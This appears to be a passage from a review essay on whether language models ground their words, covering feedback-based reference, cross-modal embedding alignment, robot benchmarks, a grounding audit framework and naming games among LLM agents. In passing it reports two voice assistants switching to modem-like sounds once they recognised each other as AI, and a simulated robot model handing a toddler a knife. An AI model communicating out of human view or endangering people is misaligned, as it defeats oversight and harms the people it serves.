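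Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that a model could have referential grounding without a body. A state inside the model refers to something if it carries information about that thing and has the function of doing so. Training on people's ratings could provide the function. Suppose that one of a model's internal states distinguishes French cities from Spanish ones, and that raters reward answers that put cities in the right country. The state then has the function of distinguishing them, and it is wrong if it puts Lyon in Spain. Taddeo and Floridi's robot had no states that could be wrong in this way. Coelho Mollo and Millière also suggest that the initial training on text might be enough in limited domains, where researchers have found internal states that track features of the world.

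Floridi and colleagues reply that any such tracking depends on text that people had already grounded. But a word can refer even when its user depends on other people. Putnam relied on experts to tell elms from beeches, and his "elm" still referred to elms.

A harder objection is that training favours answers that raters believe, because a rater usually sees an answer and not the thing it describes. If most raters wrongly thought that Lyon was in Spain, the state's function would be to match their mistake. Quigley and Maynard (2026), in *A Framework for Auditing Grounding Claims*, therefore treat the proposal as an empirical question about whether feedback on success in the world helped to keep this particular mechanism in the model. Better answers alone do not show that it did. Even if it did, the model would be connected to Lyon through its raters, so its physical grounding would depend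 on a social process.

### The same map from words and pictures

As the previous section explained, nobody can tell from a vision network's lists of numbers alone that one group came from frogs. But someone who also had lists made from text might be able to match the two sets. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (Ramidi and Scharp, 2026) reviews evidence that this is possible. Each list is an embedding, a vector that represents an item so that similar items lie close together. The paper's hypothesis is that embeddings learned separately from text, images, sounds and brain recordings share an underlying geometry.

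Suppose a text model gives cat and kitten a similarity of 0.9, cat and truck 0.2, and kitten and truck 0.1. A vision model trained without any words has three unlabelled groups of pictures. Groups A and B have a similarity of 0.1, A and C 0.2, and B and C 0.9. Only one of the six ways to pair the words with the groups makes all three similarities match: truck is A, kitten is B and cat is C.

Real embeddings don't agree this neatly, but researchers have matched them well above chance. In a study by Aho and colleagues, a program had to pair two new words with two new pictures by comparing them with pairs it already knew. It was right about 80 percent of the time when it knew 21 pairs, and about 90 percent when it knew 83. Schnaus and colleagues matched words to images without using any known pairs, with up to 100 percent accuracy in a small test with ten kinds of thing. When they used the method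 to classify a standard collection of photographs, it was right 51.1 percent of the time, where guessing would be right 10 percent of the time. Comparisons with brain recordings can be much weaker. In one study of people listening to stories, the similarities between words in a language model correlated at only about 0.09 with those in the listeners' brain responses, where 1 would be a perfect match.

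Some researchers infer that the shared geometry reveals a fundamental level of reality, like Plato's forms, but Ramidi and Scharp reject this. The shared geometry might come from the methods that produce embeddings, from the way human brains process information, or from conditions on Earth, where people collected all the data. People also tend to photograph the kinds of thing they have words for.

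A more serious difficulty for grounding is that a text-only model has relations between "cat", "kitten" and "truck", but no pictures to compare them with. Even with pictures, relations can fail to settle which word goes with which picture. If cats and kittens were equally unlike trucks in both models, swapping the two would fit just as well. The evidence shows that text contains far more information about the perceptible world than Harnad's dictionary example suggests, and that a model which later gains a camera would have a good start, but it does not show that the model could pick out a cat before gaining the camera.

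### Using words as a community does

If social practice is enough for meaning, language models may not need perception for their words to have meaning. Gubelmann's *Pragmatic norms are all you need* (2024) argues that the grounding problem arises from the theory that thinking is symbol manipulation, and applies to ordinary language only if one also accepts doubtful theories of meaning. Gubelmann follows Wittgenstein and looks for a word's meaning in its use. Training on human feedback teaches models to follow a community's norms for using words, so on this view their words mean what ours do.

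Floridi and colleagues answer that models don't take part in people's practices, even though people use models within them. A participant can give reasons, make commitments and bear responsibility, whereas training only adjusts a model's numbers. This sets the standard very high, since a two-year-old can't justify a claim or take responsibility for it either. But Gubelmann's standard has an awkward result too, because the man in Searle's room also uses Chinese in ways the community accepts. Anyone who thinks his answers mean nothing to him must require more than correct use.

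Wallis (2026), in *Communication, Vocalisation, and Language*, defends a more physical version, starting with Wittgenstein's example of a builder who calls "block!" or "slab!" and a child who learns to bring the right piece. According to Wallis, the child needs only a link between a sound and the activity of carrying slabs, not a symbol for slabs. If the child gives each of its activities a token and remembers their order, it can also predict what comes next. After building enough towers, it may fetch the pyramid for the top before the builder asks. Wallis proposes that language models do something similar with the practices they find in text, and therefore have no symbol grounding problem.

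The example does not carry over easily to language models, because the child's tokens stand for things the child has done, while a model's tokens are pieces of other people's writing. Wallis acknowledges part of this difference, blaming some of the models' mistakes, such as recommending glue on pizza, on their never having tasted glue. The argument therefore suits a robot that has carried slabs better than it suits a chatbot.

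### Language models with robot bodies

We can test whether a model that controls a robot finds the things its words refer to. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes such a test on a simulated humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. For each of ten tasks, a model had five practice episodes and could keep only the notes and code it wrote. It then attempted the task in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and layouts. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 with 43.

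GPT-6.2 Astra always managed to play a given melody on a toy piano, add a number on an abacus, and fit a part onto a cart. Some other tasks were too hard for every model. Across 90 attempts to load a dishwasher, only five dishes ended up in the rack, and no model finished with any laundry in the washing machine.

The successes are good evidence of physical grounding in Harnad's 2003 sense, the capacity to pick out what one's symbols refer to. Nobody interpreted the instruction or the abacus for the robot, and the scenes were new. However, the evidence comes from a simulation, and the total score is a poor measure of grounding because a robot can correctly identify the dishwasher and still drop the plate.

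Another simulated test separates these abilities better. 华尔街见闻's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4*, a Chinese news report, compares four general-purpose models with policies, programs trained specifically to control robots. The general models were much better at following instructions and spatial understanding, but worse at complicated handling such as opening doors and pouring. In one task, a model recognised a pot but failed to lift it because its grip was too awkward. It succeeded when the testers told it to hold the handles.

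The model could evidently find both the pot and its handles, but it lacked the connection between a pot and how to lift one, which Roy would count as part of grounding the word "pot". It gained that connection from a single sentence because it could already apply "handle" to what it saw, as in Harnad's account of theft.

A model's performance also depends on how it is connected to the robot. Anthropic found that earlier models mostly failed when they had to drive the joints themselves, but could complete real tasks by supervising a controller that was already trained. Toropov (2026), in *Modern LLMs as robot control policies*, reports that in a small test with a two-armed robot, GPT-6 Astra succeeded 90 percent of the time when it controlled movement from what it saw. When it chose ready-made motions from text descriptions, it succeeded only 25 percent of the time, on an easier test. Results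 like these apply to a particular combination of model, sensors and controller, and the same model may do much better or worse in another.

According to 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), Google DeepMind reported that a humanoid robot sorted car parts with 96 percent success on Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany. DeepMind did not disclose the number of attempts. The robot took metal brackets out of bins and put them into containers in the order the line needed. One model tracked the work while another controlled the arms and hands.

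The factory figure shows that the system is reliable, but it is weaker evidence of grounding than the 61 successes. A robot that handles a few kinds of bracket needs only a few categories, and engineers could build those in by hand, as Shakey's designers did with "pyramid". To succeed at several unrelated tasks in unfamiliar rooms, a robot must connect many words to the right objects.

A model that uses words well in text may still fail to apply them to what it sees. Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026), in *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, gave five Claude models six everyday situations, first as written descriptions and then as simulated scenes in which the model controlled a robot. In writing, the models almost always behaved well. In the simulations, they often misunderstood their surroundings, and one model brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs. The researchers designed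 the scenes to provoke failures, so the failure rates are weak evidence about ordinary use. But the gap between the two versions is what we would expect if much of a model's knowledge of toddlers and knives came from text and was only loosely connected to what it perceives.

In *A Roadmap for Embodied and Social Grounding in LLMs*, Incao, Mazzola and colleagues (2024) argue that, besides cameras and limbs, a robot needs to experience the world through an active body, build up connected experience over time, and have social skills. They take these requirements from human development, which doesn't show that every machine must meet them. There is some evidence for the second requirement, at least if it only means memory. In the RoboColiseum test, a system put a block into a box in all four layouts when it had a record of its earlier actions, but in only two without it. In both failures, it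 picked up the block and then kept repeating the same attempt to place it.

### Auditing a claim of grounding

A robot can also carry out an instruction without using the words in it. Xie and Alanwar tested robot policies in scenes where the layout had always indicated the task during training. When they changed the instruction to conflict with the layout, one policy never carried out the new instruction, and a second type of policy did so 28 percent of the time. The first type followed instructions in 97 percent of trials in a scene where only the words identified the task. An observer who had seen the robots carry out only the original instructions could easily have concluded that they understood what people told them.

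Quigley and Maynard's framework, first posted in December 2025, is meant to catch such cases. An auditor first declares what kind of meaning is at issue, what each symbol should mean, and which situations count. The audit then produces a profile rather than a single verdict. Quigley and Maynard tried it on a simulated agent that moves around a 10-by-10-unit plane. Two colour words name landmarks, and four direction words each name a one-unit step, so "red west" means the point one unit west of the red landmark. An attempt succeeds if the agent ends within 0.5 units of the target. They trained the agent on six of the eight possible commands and withheld "blue east" and "red west".

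| Property | Question | Result for the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Authenticity | Do the mechanisms belong to the system, and did it learn or evolve them? | Yes, it learned them |
| Preservation | Does each single symbol mean what it should? | Largest error 0.098 |
| Faithfulness (agreement) | Does each combination mean what it should? | Seven of eight succeed; largest error 0.580 |
| Faithfulness (cause and history) | Does the mechanism contribute to success, and did the system keep it for that reason? | It contributes; the reason is unknown |
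| Robustness | How far can a small disturbance shift the meaning? | 0.840 at worst, 0.095 on average |
| Compositionality | Do combinations follow from their parts, including new ones? | One of two new commands succeeds |

The agent failed only on "red west". It ended up 0.580 units from the target, although adding its own interpretations of the two words would have brought it close enough. It could apply each word but not combine them, and Harnad's zebra example requires the ability to combine words. Reporting only the success rate of seven out of eight would not have shown this.

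An auditor can test whether a mechanism matters by switching it off. When Quigley and Maynard disabled the part that takes in the second word, the agent's success rate fell from 7/8 to 0. The auditor can also break misleading associations before measuring an effect. In Xie and Alanwar's experiment, layout was misleadingly linked to task, and breaking that link showed that the words had no effect.

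Quigley and Maynard give no verdict on language models as a class, because a model could do well on inferences between sentences but badly on things in pictures. Their authenticity test is more lenient toward language models than Steels or Floridi would be. It counts learning from other people's examples, ratings or answers as the system's own learning, although the audit records where they came from. A model trained on human text can therefore pass. But if a researcher adds a separate program to translate the model's internal states into meanings, that program's accuracy does not count as the model's, because the program is part of the measuring instrument.

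The historical question is the hardest to answer. If researchers find the mechanism that a model uses to work out whom "she" refers to, and the model makes more mistakes without it, they have shown that the mechanism contributes now. But training might have kept it for some other benefit. Neither the simulated agent nor a trial on word embeddings met the historical condition. Quigley and Maynard also did not measure the human column of their comparison, so it is unclear whether the audit could confirm the history of ordinary human words either. The profile depends on the standard the auditor chooses. It can show that a robot applies "red" as people do, but whether that is enough for meaning is still a philosophical question.

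### Do models settle meanings with anyone?

Quigley and Maynard allow for social meaning in their framework, but say that ways of measuring it are less settled. We can still ask, on each of Cangelosi's three timescales, whether a model works out meanings with others or only reproduces meanings that people have already agreed on.

People readily create new names within a single conversation. Xie and Alanwar describe an experiment in which pairs of people repeatedly referred to the same abstract figure. One pair began with a long description of someone ice skating with two arms stuck out in front, and ended with "the ice skater". A language model will usually take up such a name from its user. This is a small, one-sided form of social grounding, since the model mostly adopts what the user proposes. The conversation does not change the model's network, so the name is lost in the next conversation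 unless the system saves a note of it.

Models can also agree with each other. In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2025), Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli had groups of 24 to 200 language-model agents play a naming game. In each round, two agents each picked a name from a shared list, gaining points if the names matched and losing points if they did not. Agents could remember only their own recent rounds and were not told that they belonged to a group, but the groups still settled on common names. Some names won more often than others even when single agents had no preference for them, and a small minority of agents that stuck to a different name could make the whole group switch.

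This reproduces the positive feedback that Steels and Vogt found in robots, and shows that language models don't need a central authority to agree on a convention. But the names did not stand for anything the agents perceived, and the experimenters supplied both the list and the points. The agents settled on a shared form without a shared meaning, as in the simulations of language evolution that Vogt criticised. Xie and Alanwar mention a 2025 demonstration in which two voice assistants recognised each other as AI and switched from English to modem-like sounds, which changed the signal but not its meaning.

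Over the years, language models may be changing human language more than their users change them. Xie and Alanwar report that words ChatGPT favours became abruptly more common in people's spontaneous speech within two years of its release. They also cite evidence that training models to behave as people want reduces the variety of concepts they express, and that no model matches the variety in a human population. Even "penguin" has several measurably different meanings among people, though speakers tend to assume that everyone shares theirs. A model that expresses a narrower range of meanings and talks to millions of people could make their usage more alike without negotiating meanings with any of them. Its own usage changes mainly when its developers retrain it, partly on text that people wrote after talking to models. This one-sided relationship fits Taniguchi and colleagues' theory of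 collective predictive coding, in which a language model approximates what a community has already put into its language.

An experiment closer to the Talking Heads would give models cameras that show the same objects from different sides, with no list of names to choose from. If the models invented words that newcomers, including people, could learn and apply to new objects, they would have created shared symbols of their own.
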